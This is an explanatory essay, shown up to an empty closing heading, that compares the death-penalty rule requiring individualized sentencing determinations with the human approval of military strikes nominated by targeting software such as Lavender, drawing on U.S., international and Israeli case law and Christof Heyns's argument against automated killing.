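# Individualized determination in death-penalty law and the approval of AI-nominated strikes

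## Two procedures for deciding that a person will be killed

No American court may sentence a person to death under a law that makes death the automatic penalty for a category of crime. The Supreme Court set that rule in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), and international human rights bodies have since taken much the same position. A death sentence can stand only if someone considered the facts about the particular defendant and was free to decide either way. Lawyers call such a decision an individualized determination.

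Armed forces have begun to use software that searches intelligence on large numbers of people and proposes some of them as targets, which a human then approves or rejects. Critics of automated killing have judged it by the death-penalty rule. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, did so most directly, in 2017. Whether a rule made for prisoners can apply in war depends a good deal on how the two procedures work.

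### A capital case

In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Death Sentence* (2024) chapter requires a federal prosecutor who wants a death sentence to serve a signed notice on the defendant a reasonable time before trial. The notice lists the aggravating factors the government proposes to prove. These are facts that count in favor of death, such as killing for payment, torturing the victim or killing several people in one episode. A defendant who cannot afford a lawyer gets one or more at public expense. At least one lawyer appointed before judgment must have been admitted to practice in the trial court for at least five years and have at least three years' experience trying felonies there.

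After a guilty verdict, the judge holds a separate sentencing hearing, usually before the jury that convicted, although the defendant may ask for the judge alone to decide if the prosecution agrees. Two decisions remain, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Tuilaepa v. California* (1994). Eligibility is the finding that the defendant belongs to the class of people the state may lawfully execute. Selection is the decision whether an eligible defendant should be sentenced to death.

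Tuilaepa shot a man dead while robbing a bar in Long Beach. He became eligible for the death penalty when the jury convicted him of first-degree murder and found that he had killed during a robbery, one of California's 19 "special circumstances". The jurors then had to consider, among other things, the circumstances of the crime, any history of violence and his age. They unanimously chose a death sentence.

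In a federal murder case, a defendant is eligible for the death penalty only if prosecutors prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant killed intentionally or acted with one of three other culpable states of mind, which extend to reckless disregard for human life during an act of violence. The jurors must also unanimously find at least one statutory aggravating factor by the same standard of proof. If they find none, the judge must impose a sentence other than death. States limit eligibility in different ways. According to Capital Punishment in Context's *Federal Constitutional Rules Governing Penalty Phase Procedure*, Texas does much of this at the trial itself, by defining capital murder narrowly.

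The rules are looser at the selection stage. The defendant may offer mitigating evidence, which is any fact about character, record or crime that might be a reason for a sentence less than death. The mitigating factors in the U.S. Code include duress, a minor part in the killing, the lack of a significant criminal record, severe mental disturbance and anything else in the defendant's background that weighs against death. The ordinary rules of evidence do not apply, though the judge may exclude material that would mislead or unfairly prejudice the jury. The defendant need only show that a mitigating fact is more likely true than not, and a juror may rely on one that the other eleven reject. The jurors then decide whether the aggravating factors outweigh the mitigating ones by enough to justify death. They can recommend death only by a unanimous vote, and the judge must follow that recommendation.

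The two decisions differ in kind as well as in procedure. In *Kansas v. Carr* (2016) the U.S. Supreme Court called eligibility "a purely factual determination" and the final weighing "mostly a question of mercy." In jury instructions from a U.S. District Court, the judge tells jurors that the choice of sentence is "a uniquely personal judgment" and that a conviction for premeditated murder creates no presumption in favor of death.

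The case of Louis Jones, whom a federal jury sentenced for killing Tracie Joy McBride, illustrates both decisions. As the Fifth Circuit recounts, the jury first found unanimously that Jones had killed McBride intentionally. The defense proposed 11 mitigating factors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Jones v. United States*, ten of them were each accepted by at least one juror, and seven jurors found a further factor of their own. All twelve still recommended death. A jury can therefore accept much of the mitigation and decide that the defendant will be killed anyway. The procedure ensures that the jurors have the mitigation in front of them and can act on it.

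The two stages are less separate in practice than the Court's terms suggest. Lynch argues in *Double Duty*, based on California's system, that jurors who decide both eligibility and sentence do not easily keep the two decisions apart. The robbery that made Tuilaepa eligible for the death penalty was also part of the crime the jurors had to weigh when they chose his sentence.

A defendant sentenced to death can then appeal. Under the federal statute, the appeal judges review the whole record, consider whether passion, prejudice or any other arbitrary factor influenced the sentence, and give written reasons. The prisoner stays in custody until the appeals run out. An appeal court can overturn the sentence. In the case that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregg v. Georgia*, Georgia's own supreme court had set aside the death sentences for armed robbery, partly because the state's courts had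 rarely imposed death for that crime.

### A strike

In war, an attacker does not have to convict the target of a crime. Combatants, the members of the armed forces of a party to an international armed conflict, are lawful targets at any time, even when asleep in barracks. They stop being lawful targets if they surrender, are captured, or are incapacitated by wounds or sickness. Medics and chaplains have separate protection. On the usual view, fighters of organized armed groups can also be attacked because of their membership. Attacking people because they belong to a group, whatever they are doing at the time, is called status-based targeting. Civilians are protected from attack unless they participate directly in hostilities, for instance by planting a mine on a patrol route, and they lose that protection only for as long as they are participating.

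Three rules govern the attack itself. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at those people and at military objects, not at protected civilians or civilian objects. The rule of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The death of a lawful target does not count as harm when judging proportionality.

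Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how NATO, the Western military alliance, turns these rules into a working routine for targets that it knows about in advance:

1. The alliance's political council decides which sets of targets planners may consider, and the commander issues guidance.
2. Analysts find a candidate, identify and locate it, describe what it does and assess its significance to the enemy. It then goes on a list of candidates.
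3. Other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and current and whether its sources are credible.
4. Reviewers ask whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when it may shoot. Military lawyers normally advise here.
5. Staff put forward the targets that pass and rank them by their value to the commander's plan. Planners look at weapons and at the likely harm to civilians.
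6. The commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves the target for attack.
7. The unit that carries out the attack must first satisfy itself that the person or object in front of it is the one on the list.

NATO doctrine uses "nomination" only for the fifth step. In the wider sense, nomination is any proposal to attack a target, whether by an analyst or by software, and it can happen much earlier. American practice is broadly the same. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Targeting Analyst* job description, the analyst builds an electronic folder on each target, and senior analysts present candidate targets to the intelligence agencies for vetting and to a commander for approval.

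When a target is identified too late for this routine, forces use a process known in doctrine as dynamic targeting. They apply the same criteria faster and less formally, and Sari notes that the resulting file may contain less information. Because people move around, a strike on a person can easily go through this faster process.

An officer of one of the warring sides approves a strike, whereas a jury or judge decides a capital case. The evidence for a strike is intelligence, much of it secret. The legal standard is to do everything feasible to verify the target, with no equivalent of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The target gets no notice and has no advocate. No appeal court reviews the decision before the attack, and an inquiry afterwards cannot undo it. The same procedure also applies to things other than people, since NATO's definition of a target includes areas, structures and objects,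 although the United States has reserved the right to use a narrower definition.

### Where the software comes in

A classifier is software that sorts people or objects into classes, usually by giving each a score. An email spam filter is one example. Engineers typically train a classifier on correctly labeled past examples, from which it learns which features tend to go with which label. The score it gives a new case represents how strongly the case resembles the class of interest. The threshold is the score above which the software flags the case.

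Suppose an army uses a machine to score 100,000 people from 0 to 100 and sets the threshold at 90, which flags 500 of them. An officer then lowers the threshold to 80, and the list grows to 2,000 because of that decision, although the 1,500 people added have done nothing new.

The best-known military example is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces have used. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes it as essentially a database of people. The system combines patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score, the inferred likelihood that a person poses a threat. It then ranks people by score and flags those at the top for possible lethal action. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mostly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so the details deserve some caution. A companion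 system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures. Israel claims that a human operator must always approve any lethal or destructive action.

Neither system fires anything, so neither is an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once active, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980, fits this definition because it detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without operator input during the engagement. Software that nominates targets is a decision-support system. Sari explains that, by definition, at least one layer of human decision-making comes between such a system's output and any physical force.

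How much the human approver actually decides varies. Sometimes the software informs a decision that is still open, and sometimes the operator can do little but confirm the software's choice. Wood and colleagues worry that target-nominating software in particular lets people offload the choice of who might live or die, even where the formal decision remains theirs. They also insist that an objection to one type of military AI does not automatically apply to another. For the death-penalty comparison, this means that an argument against a weapon that picks its own targets may fail, or may need different premises, when a person has to approve the strike.

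### Eligibility without selection

Much of the targeting routine concerns eligibility. Analysts establish who the person is, reviewers ask whether the law permits an attack on him, and the unit checks that it has found the right man. Officers also choose among eligible targets, and military doctrine calls the whole narrowing process "target selection." The term is misleading in a comparison with capital law, because the military choice depends on factors such as the target's value to the enemy, the weapons available and the risk to civilians. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, does require an attacker choosing among objectives that offer a similar military advantage to pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least. That rule protects the people nearby but gives the target himself no claim to mercy.

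A hypothetical conscript of nineteen was drafted a month ago under threat of prison, has hurt nobody, and is asleep in his barracks. In a capital trial, his lawyer would put his youth, the coercion and his clean record before the jury, which would have to consider them. In war he is a combatant, and none of these facts affects whether the enemy may kill him. The law of war permits the killing but does not require it, so the enemy commander may spare him out of mercy or to save ammunition. On the prevailing reading, the choice is the attacker's, though some lawyers hold that an attacker who could capture him without risk must do so.

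Capital law has an eligibility stage and a selection stage, while the only question about the target in the law of war is whether he is eligible. A demand for "individualized determination" in strikes could therefore mean two things. It could mean that the approver must establish, from facts about this person, that he is a combatant, a fighter or a civilian directly participating in hostilities, and not just someone whose phone records resemble a fighter's. Or it could mean that the approver must also consider whether to spare a person whom the software has classified correctly. The first demand is close to duties that attackers already have, but the second would require them to consider a kind of mercy that the law of war has never required. Which of the two stages, if either, should strike approval include?

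## What death-penalty law requires before a person is sentenced to die

American capital law requires both stages. The Supreme Court established this requirement between 1972 and 1987, mostly by striking down state laws that skipped the selection stage.

### Two answers to *Furman*

Before 1972, death-penalty states generally let jurors choose between death and prison without guidance on how to choose. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) the Supreme Court held that this violated the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments. Each of the nine justices wrote a separate opinion, and two of the five in the majority thought the death penalty unconstitutional under any procedure. Justices Stewart and White raised the objection that mattered later, that juries sentenced so few murderers to death, with so little to distinguish them from the murderers they spared, that the sentence was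 imposed more or less at random.

States that wanted to keep the death penalty could either guide the jury's discretion or remove it. Under Georgia's scheme for guiding it, as the U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Gregg*, jurors had to find at least one of ten listed aggravating circumstances beyond a reasonable doubt before they could impose death, and the state's supreme court then had to compare each death sentence with the penalties in similar cases. North Carolina removed the jury's discretion. Its supreme court struck out the clause that let juries recommend life imprisonment, and in 1974 the legislature re-enacted the murder statute with death as the only sentence for first-degree murder.

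Nevada had already done something similar in 1973. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sumner v. Shuman* (1987), the preamble to the state's law said that legislators wanted to prevent arbitrary and capricious death sentences. Their argument was respectable. If the problem was that juries treated similar murderers differently, a law that gave every such murderer the same sentence seemed to solve it.

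On July 2, 1976, the Supreme Court ruled on five of the new death-penalty statutes. It upheld those of Georgia, Florida and Texas, which guided the sentencer's discretion, and struck down those of North Carolina and Louisiana, which made death sentences mandatory for certain crimes.

### What was wrong with an automatic sentence

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) arose from a convenience store robbery by four men. James Woodson had been drinking heavily that day. To make him sober up and come along, Luby Waxton hit him in the face and threatened to kill him. Woodson, who had a rifle, and the fourth man kept watch from the car while Waxton and Leonard Tucker went inside. According to the prosecution, Waxton shot the cashier dead at point-blank range, but Waxton said that Tucker had fired. Tucker and the fourth man pleaded guilty to lesser offenses and testified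 for the prosecution. Waxton asked for the same deal, and the prosecutor refused. Woodson said that Waxton had forced him to take part and would not plead guilty to anything.

The jury convicted Woodson and Waxton of first-degree murder, and the statute required death for both. Tucker, who had gone into the store and carried out the money, got concurrent prison terms, the longer being 20 to 30 years. So even under the mandatory law, the prosecutor had plenty of discretion in deciding whose plea to accept.

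Five justices voted to set the death sentences aside. Stewart, Powell and Stevens did so because the sentences were automatic, while Brennan and Marshall did so because they opposed the death penalty altogether. The objection to automatic sentences, which later courts and critics quote, began as the view of three of the nine justices.

Part of that reasoning was historical. In 1791, when the Eighth Amendment was adopted, every state imposed death automatically for certain crimes. Jurors disliked this almost from the start and acquitted people they knew to be guilty. Pennsylvania responded in 1794 by dividing murder into degrees and keeping the automatic sentence only for first-degree murder, but jurors still refused to convict. Tennessee gave its juries a choice of sentence in 1838, and by 1963 every state that still had the death penalty had done the same for murder. The three justices concluded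 that American society had rejected automatic death sentences. They believed that the states that brought these sentences back after *Furman* were only trying to keep capital punishment in a form the Court would accept.

Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, read the same history differently. He argued that because a jury must be unanimous to convict, one stubborn juror could block a verdict that the other eleven wanted. He added that many people supported discretionary sentencing because they expected it to produce more convictions, and that ten states had chosen mandatory death over no death penalty at all. He has a point about motives, because a legislature that drops an automatic sentence to stop guilty people from going free has not necessarily judged the sentence cruel. His point about stubborn jurors is weaker. Juries that could choose freely generally imposed death in fewer than 20 percent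 of capital murder convictions, which is too low a rate for a few eccentric jurors to explain.

The three justices also argued that the mandatory law did not achieve its own purpose. If jurors acquit because they find death too harsh, a defendant's life depends on his jury's willingness to break its oath. No standards guide that choice and no appeal court can review it. Washington, D.C., had an automatic death sentence for first-degree murder until 1962, and juries there convicted in only 12 of the 60 first-degree murder trials held between July 1953 and February 1960, according to figures compiled by a former federal prosecutor. The low rate was attributed to jurors' reluctance to impose the penalty. Rehnquist found this part of the opinion inexplicable, since a Georgia jury could also spare a murderer for no stated reason and the Court had just upheld Georgia's law. The difference must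 be that Georgia law openly allowed the choice, gave jurors a list of aggravating factors to start from, and had a court review any death sentence.

The remaining argument concerned respect for the person. North Carolina's law gave no weight to the offender's character and record or to the circumstances of the crime, so it excluded the "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind." It treated convicted people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass" rather than as individual human beings. Once the jury had convicted Woodson, the drinking, the blow, the threat and the fact that he stayed in the car could not affect his sentence.

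The justices added that death differs from life imprisonment more than a hundred-year term differs from a term of one or two years, so a court needs greater assurance that death is the appropriate punishment in the specific case. Rehnquist agreed that execution is irreversible, but he thought this was a reason for special care over the trial and the fact-finding, and nobody was questioning the fairness of Woodson's trial. His objection has some force, because finality is an excellent reason to get eligibility right but does not by itself explain why a person who is certainly eligible should have a further chance to be spared. The justices needed the argument from respect to explain that, and so does anyone who wants to apply the selection stage outside a courtroom.

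Louisiana's lawmakers had defined first-degree murder more narrowly than North Carolina's. Under the statute the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed in *Roberts v. Louisiana* (1976), a conviction for that crime brought a death sentence even if the jury recommended mercy. The judge also had to offer every jury the lesser verdicts of second-degree murder and manslaughter, whether or not any evidence supported them. The same three justices thought this practically invited jurors to disregard their oaths when they found death too severe. They also said that a narrower definition could not make an automatic death sentence constitutional, because the people it covers still differ from one another.

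### Any fact the defendant offers

Ohio law required a death sentence unless the judge found that the victim had helped bring about the crime, that the defendant had acted under duress or strong provocation, or that the crime was mainly the product of psychosis or mental deficiency. None of these applied to Sandra Lockett, aged 21, who had waited in the getaway car during a pawnshop robbery in which an accomplice shot the owner. The law did not list her age, her minor part in the crime or her lack of intent to kill as grounds for sparing her, and the trial judge said he had no alternative to a death sentence.

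In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) the Supreme Court reversed a death sentence imposed under an Ohio law that limited in advance which facts could count toward a lesser sentence. Four justices found the law invalid because the sentencer must be free to consider, as a reason for a lesser sentence, any aspect of the defendant's character or record and any circumstance of the offense that the defendant puts forward.

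A majority adopted that position in *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982). Monty Lee Eddings was sixteen when he shot a highway patrol officer. The trial judge took his youth into account but believed the law did not allow him to consider the boy's violent upbringing. The Supreme Court sent the case back, ruling that a judge may give a brutal childhood little weight but may not refuse to consider it. The Court later said in *Shuman* that the sentencer must listen to the defendant's evidence, not just allow it to be presented.

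### A murder committed under a life sentence

The Court had repeatedly left open whether a legislature could still require death in one situation, when a prisoner committed murder while already serving a life sentence. The argument for an automatic death sentence is strongest for these prisoners, because they are very few, have all been convicted of a very serious crime, and are already serving the life sentence that is the usual alternative to death.

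A 1973 Nevada law made death the only sentence for a murder committed by someone serving life without parole. Raymond Shuman was sentenced under this law. He and Melvin Rowland had received life without parole for a 1958 roadside robbery in which a truck driver was fatally shot. In 1975 a Nevada jury convicted Shuman of murdering a fellow inmate, whom he had burned with a flammable liquid, apparently after a fight about opening a window near their cells. By 1987 he appeared to be one of only three people in the country under a mandatory death sentence.

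What was left to consider? Justice Blackmun, writing for six members of the Court, began with what the conviction had established. It proved that Shuman had committed murder in prison and that he had an earlier conviction serious enough for life without parole. It proved nothing else about him, and Blackmun listed several matters that a sentencer might want to know:

- **His part in the prison killing.** People guilty of the same murder can have played very different roles. An Alabama prisoner named Johnny Harris, also serving life, received an automatic death sentence after a guard died in a prison uprising. Harris said that other inmates had coerced him into joining. The ringleader was not serving life, so the automatic sentence did not apply to him, and he got 31 years.
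- **The earlier crime.** Nevada allowed life without parole for kidnapping, rape and some batteries as well as for murder. Nationally, more than 35 percent of the life terms imposed in 1982 were for crimes other than murder. Shuman's own earlier conviction was for murder, but both robbers had confessed that Rowland fired the shot while Shuman stayed in the car.
- **The years in between.** Shuman had spent about 15 years in prison. The killing might have been an isolated act or the latest of many.
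- **His condition at the time.** Youth, drink, drugs or extreme emotional disturbance can reduce a person's responsibility without amounting to a legal defense.

Even Nevada's prison disciplinary code varied the punishment for murdering another inmate, typically from three to five years of segregation, depending on the mitigating and aggravating factors.

Nevada argued that only certain death could deter a man serving life, because he has nothing more to lose. Blackmun replied that a life prisoner can still receive a death sentence under a statute that lets the jury choose, and that every prison system in the country was by then operating without automatic death sentences. He answered the argument that no other punishment was available by noting that prisons can withdraw privileges or move an inmate to harsher custody. A sentence of life without parole also did not rule out release in Nevada.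 The state had commuted Rowland's sentence and paroled him in 1977, and since 1975 it had paroled 17 people with the same sentence.

Justice White, joined by Rehnquist and Scalia, dissented. He thought a legislature could decide for this whole narrow class that no mitigating evidence short of a legal defense could ever outweigh the crime. In his view, a hearing gave the inmate a chance of "essentially no punishment at all" for taking another life.

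White's position is coherent, and Blackmun never claimed that any particular fact should have saved Shuman. He did have evidence that jurors would spare some people in the category, since Alabama juries, when the law gave them the choice, had sometimes chosen life for prisoners in this position. White could have answered that a legislature may be stricter than a jury. The majority relied on what it called fundamental respect for humanity, which required letting the defendant present his evidence even if it was unlikely to succeed. Shuman was entitled to a hearing, but the judgment did not prevent Nevada from seeking another death sentence at the end of it.

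### A duty to consider, with no promise of mercy

The rule is narrower than its language about humanity might suggest. It applies to death sentences. *Woodson* itself described individualized sentencing in other cases as enlightened policy and no constitutional requirement, and in *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991) the Court upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing cocaine. (It has since forbidden mandatory life without parole for offenders under 18.)

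The rule requiring individualized sentencing allows classification. In *Tuilaepa v. California* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the eligibility decision "fits the crime within a defined classification." The Constitution requires this classification because without it any murderer could face death. Eligibility factors should be factual enough for an appeal court to check, though a rigid numerical cutoff can still be unconstitutional, as the Court held of Florida's IQ cutoff in *Hall v. Florida* (2014). Selection, the decision whether an eligible defendant should be sentenced to death, must remain open to any mitigating evidence the defendant can present. North Carolina's error was to let the classification decide both eligibility and selection. These cases don't support an objection to software simply because it sorts people into classes.

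The law may also tell jurors what verdict to return once they have weighed the evidence. Pennsylvania's statute required a death verdict if the jury found an aggravating circumstance and no mitigating one, or if the aggravating circumstances outweighed the mitigating ones. Scott Blystone, who had robbed and killed a hitchhiker, chose to present no mitigating evidence, against his lawyer's advice. The jury found that he had killed during a robbery, found no mitigating circumstances, and sentenced him to death as the statute required. He argued that the statute in effect made the death sentence mandatory. In *Blystone v. Pennsylvania* (1990), the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that Pennsylvania had met the requirement of an individualized determination by allowing the jury to consider all relevant mitigating evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Justices Uphold California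 Death Penalty Statute* reported that California jurors are similarly told they "shall impose" death if they conclude that aggravation outweighs mitigation.

The Court went further in *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), again upholding a law by five to four. Kansas required death unless the mitigating circumstances outweighed the aggravating ones, so jurors who found them equally balanced had to vote for death. The majority reasoned that a state may decide how to break a tie if it lets jurors hear and weigh every mitigating fact. Justice Souter dissented, arguing that a state should not execute people when the argument for death has failed to persuade the jury.

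Although the laws of Pennsylvania and Kansas use the words "shall impose," a death sentence under them depends on the jurors' own judgment of the person and the crime. The North Carolina law struck down in *Woodson* left no room for that judgment, because death followed from the crime. In Pennsylvania and Kansas, each juror still decides how much an unhappy childhood or a minor role should count, so a juror who thinks the defendant should live can generally reach that result by giving the mitigation more weight.

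Jurors do not have to be lenient, or even sympathetic. In *California v. Brown* (1987) the Court upheld an instruction telling them not to be swayed by mere sympathy. Justice O'Connor wrote in that case that the sentence should be a "reasoned moral response to the defendant's background, character, and crime." The sentencer must therefore have the facts about the person and the power to act on them. If the sentencer considers everything and still chooses death, the state has complied with the rule.

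### Whether consistency and individual consideration conflict

*Furman* requires states to limit discretion so that similar defendants receive similar sentences, while *Woodson* and *Lockett* require them to keep it wide so that each defendant receives individual consideration. Suppose two men with the same record commit the same kind of robbery and murder, and each offers evidence that he was beaten as a child. One jury is moved by the evidence and spares the defendant, but the other imposes a death sentence. Both men received individual consideration, yet their sentences differ on similar facts.

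In his concurring opinion in *Walton v. Arizona* (1990), Justice Scalia concluded that the demand to limit the sentencer's discretion could not be reconciled with the demand to leave the sentencer free to show mercy. Rehnquist had complained about this conflict in 1976. Other justices had acknowledged a tension between the two demands, which Scalia compared to saying that there was a tension between the Allies and the Axis powers. In his view, a list of aggravating factors achieves little if a juror may then spare the defendant for any reason. Since he found no basis for *Woodson* and *Lockett* in the Constitution's text, he announced that he would no longer vote to overturn a death sentence because a state had restricted the sentencer's discretion to show mercy.

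Justice Blackmun came to agree that the demands conflict but drew the opposite conclusion. He had dissented in *Woodson* and then written the Court's opinion in *Shuman*. In *Callins v. Collins* (1994), he wrote that after twenty years the Court had failed to make the death penalty both consistent and individual. He thought justice required both, so the penalty had to be abandoned. He repeated this view that June in *Espinoza v. California* (1994), where he would have vacated a group of death sentences that the other justices declined to review.

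The usual reply is that the two demands apply at different stages. The law must be consistent about who is eligible for death, drawing a clear line around the worst murders, and must then consider people individually when selecting among those inside that line. Justice Stevens gave this answer to Scalia in *Walton*, describing a pyramid in which rules control the large group of killers at the base and discretion operates only near the top. On this view, the two men in the example have no complaint about inconsistency, because both committed a crime for which death is a permissible sentence and one received mercy that the state did not owe him.

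This answers the claim that the demands are contradictory, but how reassuring it is depends on how well a state follows the scheme. If the eligible class is large, sentences depend mostly on discretion, and the variation that troubled the Court in *Furman* returns at the selection stage. California's long list of special circumstances, for example, makes many murderers eligible. The Supreme Court conceded in *Tuilaepa* that the two inquiries can be "in some tension," at least when they occur at the same time, which is consistent with Lynch's doubts about whether jurors keep them apart. Appeals are only a partial remedy because, as Rehnquist observed, a court that compares sentences can overturn an unusual death sentence but cannot correct the unexplained leniency that made it unusual.

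The dispute is relevant beyond the courts because consistency is the best argument for any fixed rule. A score and a threshold treat everyone with the same data alike, which twelve jurors or a tired officer may not do. Death-penalty law allows some inconsistency at the selection stage so that the sentencer can consider the person, but not at the eligibility stage.

### Courts outside the United States

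Much of the argument in *Woodson* depended on American history and the behavior of American juries. Courts elsewhere have reached similar results without either, usually on grounds of fairness, human dignity or the right to life.

India's Supreme Court ruled on the issue in *Shuman* four years before the American court did. Section 303 of the Indian Penal Code required death for anyone who committed murder while under a life sentence. In *Mithu v. State of Punjab* (1983), the court struck the section down as arbitrary and unfair. The judges saw no good reason to deny these prisoners the judicial discretion the code allowed in other murder cases, and thought that a legislature could not make relevant circumstances irrelevant.

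The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty in this area, permits the death penalty for the most serious crimes but forbids arbitrary deprivation of life. The United Nations Human Rights Committee hears complaints under it. In *Thompson v. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines* (2000), the complainant had been automatically sentenced to death for murdering a small girl. The Committee found that the law imposed death solely because of the category of crime, without regard to the circumstances of the defendant or the offense, and that executing him on that basis would be arbitrary (paragraph 8.2). He could ask the government for a pardon, but the Committee did not think this an adequate substitute, because the executive considers many things besides the merits of the case when granting pardons.

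Several members dissented, including Lord Colville and David Kretzmer. They pointed out that the treaty limits capital punishment to the most serious crimes and contains no rule that the choice of sentence must be left to a judge. The law of murder already excludes people with a defense such as provocation, and the power of pardon exists for the hard cases that remain. The dissenters were right that the text contains no such rule, and the majority had to derive it from the word "arbitrary."

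In 2018 the Committee adopted the majority's position as its general interpretation of the treaty. Its General Comment 36 says that the sentencing court must consider the offender's personal circumstances and the particular circumstances of the crime, and that mandatory death sentences leaving the court no discretion are arbitrary. General comments are authoritative but do not bind states as a treaty does. The international rule is easier to apply to killings that are not punishments, such as those in war, because the treaty's ban on arbitrary killing covers every deprivation of life, while the Eighth Amendment covers only punishment.

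In *Reyes v. The Queen* (2002), the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for several Caribbean countries, ruled on a Belize law that made death the automatic sentence for murder by shooting. Patrick Reyes had shot two neighbors in a dispute over a fence. Lord Bingham wrote that condemning a man without letting him try to persuade the court that death would be disproportionate denies his basic humanity. This is close to the argument from respect in *Woodson*, but it emphasizes the defendant's chance to speak. Kenya's Supreme Court followed in *Muruatetu v. Republic* (2017), holding the mandatory death sentence for murder unconstitutional. Judges could still choose a death sentence, and the court made clear in 2021 that its ruling covered only murder, not other capital crimes.

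Courts and human rights bodies widely support the rule against mandatory death sentences, but not all states have accepted it. Singapore, for example, retains mandatory death for intentional murder as a matter of policy. Trinidad and Tobago also still has an automatic death sentence for murder, but the decision upholding it is poor evidence against the rule. In *Chandler v. The State* (2022), nine judges of the Privy Council accepted that such a sentence is cruel and unusual, but upheld it because the country's constitution has a savings clause, which protects laws older than the constitution from challenge under its bill of rights.

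### Israel's default sentence

The most recent test comes from Israel, where a bill before the Knesset in 2025 became law on March 30, 2026, by 62 votes to 48. Its main text appears to make the death penalty mandatory. According to The Media Line's *Knesset Passes Death Penalty Law for Terrorists With Netanyahu's Support* (2026), the sentence of a terrorist who intentionally causes a death in an act of terrorism "is death." The judges need not be unanimous, the prison service must hang the person within 90 days, and no one may grant a pardon.

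Israel's law leaves judges some discretion, but how much depends on the court. Jewish Insider's *Knesset approves death penalty for Palestinian terrorists convicted of murder* (2026) explains that civilian courts may impose death on people who kill with the aim of denying the existence of the State of Israel. Military courts in the West Bank try Palestinians under a stricter provision, which excludes Israelis and Israeli residents. The army's regional commander brought it into force by an order of May 17. The Jerusalem Post's *Adalah petitions High Court to stop prosecution under death penalty law* reports that under this provision an intentional killing that meets the listed conditions carries death unless the court finds special circumstances that justify life imprisonment and records its reasons. These are reasons to spare the defendant, whereas California uses "special circumstances"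 for facts that make a defendant eligible for death.

The option of life imprisonment was added late. Bulin reports in *Israeli parliament passes death penalty law for terrorists*, citing *Haaretz*, that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu pressed for softer wording because some provisions were considered unconstitutional or contrary to international law. Military representatives still warned that the law contradicted treaties Israel had signed.

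The military provision is not fully mandatory under *Woodson*, because a judge can choose life, but it may still fail under *Lockett*. Ohio's judges could also avoid a death sentence if they found one of the facts listed in the law, and the Supreme Court struck the law down because the list was too short. The military provision's fate under *Lockett* therefore depends on what military judges accept as special. If a defendant's youth, minor role or clean record can qualify, the provision resembles the Kansas statute, under which death is the default but mitigating facts can prevent it. If those facts are too ordinary to count, most defendants will receive an automatic death sentence. The ban on pardons adds a problem under international law, because the Covenant, which Israel has ratified, gives everyone under a death sentence the right to seek a pardon.

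Military prosecutors filed the first indictment under the provision on November 30, 2026, against Qadri Samara, whom they accuse of shooting an Israeli man at a spring in the West Bank. Adalah, a legal organization for the rights of Palestinians in Israel, and four other rights groups asked the High Court of Justice to halt such prosecutions. They argued that a default death sentence influences, long before any verdict, whether a defendant admits the allegations or negotiates a plea, and might lead him to confess falsely. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court leaves Israel's new death penalty framework in force for now* reported on December 2 that Justice Yechiel Kasher had declined to issue an immediate order. He gave the other side 14 days to respond. The court has scheduled a hearing on the law itself for January 17, 2027. Unless it intervenes, the judges who try Samara may be the first to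 decide what counts as a special circumstance.

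## The argument from mandatory death sentences to automated killing

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns asks whether autonomous weapons can hit the right people at least as reliably as soldiers do and, if they can, whether anyone should use them. He discusses the death penalty in answering the second question, where he assumes that the weapon works and that the person it kills is a lawful target. His objection therefore does not depend on the weapon making mistakes.

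### Deciding in advance

Heyns objects that the decision to kill comes too early. A programmer who writes a targeting algorithm, or a commander who switches on a weapon that uses it, decides who will die before knowing who those people are or what they will be doing. Heyns describes this as deciding in advance, in the abstract and on hypothetical scenarios. A legislature does the same when it orders judges to sentence to death every defendant who meets certain criteria. For this comparison, he relies on the Human Rights Committee's decision in *Thompson* rather than on *Woodson*. *Thompson* suits his argument because it rests on the ban on arbitrary killing, which also applies in war.

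He finds the same fault in a German law that let the defense minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2006, partly because shooting down the plane would violate the dignity of the people on board. This example supports his argument less than the death penalty does. The law let the minister give the order but did not require it, so someone would still have considered the actual plane. The passengers were also innocent, and they would have had the same complaint however carefully the minister considered them.

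A computer treats like cases alike, which some might call the best protection against arbitrary killing. Heyns answers that war seldom presents the same situation twice in exactly the same detail, so a consistent response may be too blunt. That is a good reason to doubt that the weapon will choose well, but it belongs to his first question. The comparison with mandatory sentences needs an objection that would hold even if the weapon chose perfectly.

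Heyns describes two thresholds that a human attacker has to pass. The law must allow the use of force, and a person must also judge that force is necessary and warranted in the particular case. A fully autonomous weapon removes the second threshold. The two thresholds correspond fairly closely to eligibility and selection in a capital case, except that no law obliges a soldier to consider mercy. His example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for the Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety.

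### What Heyns allows

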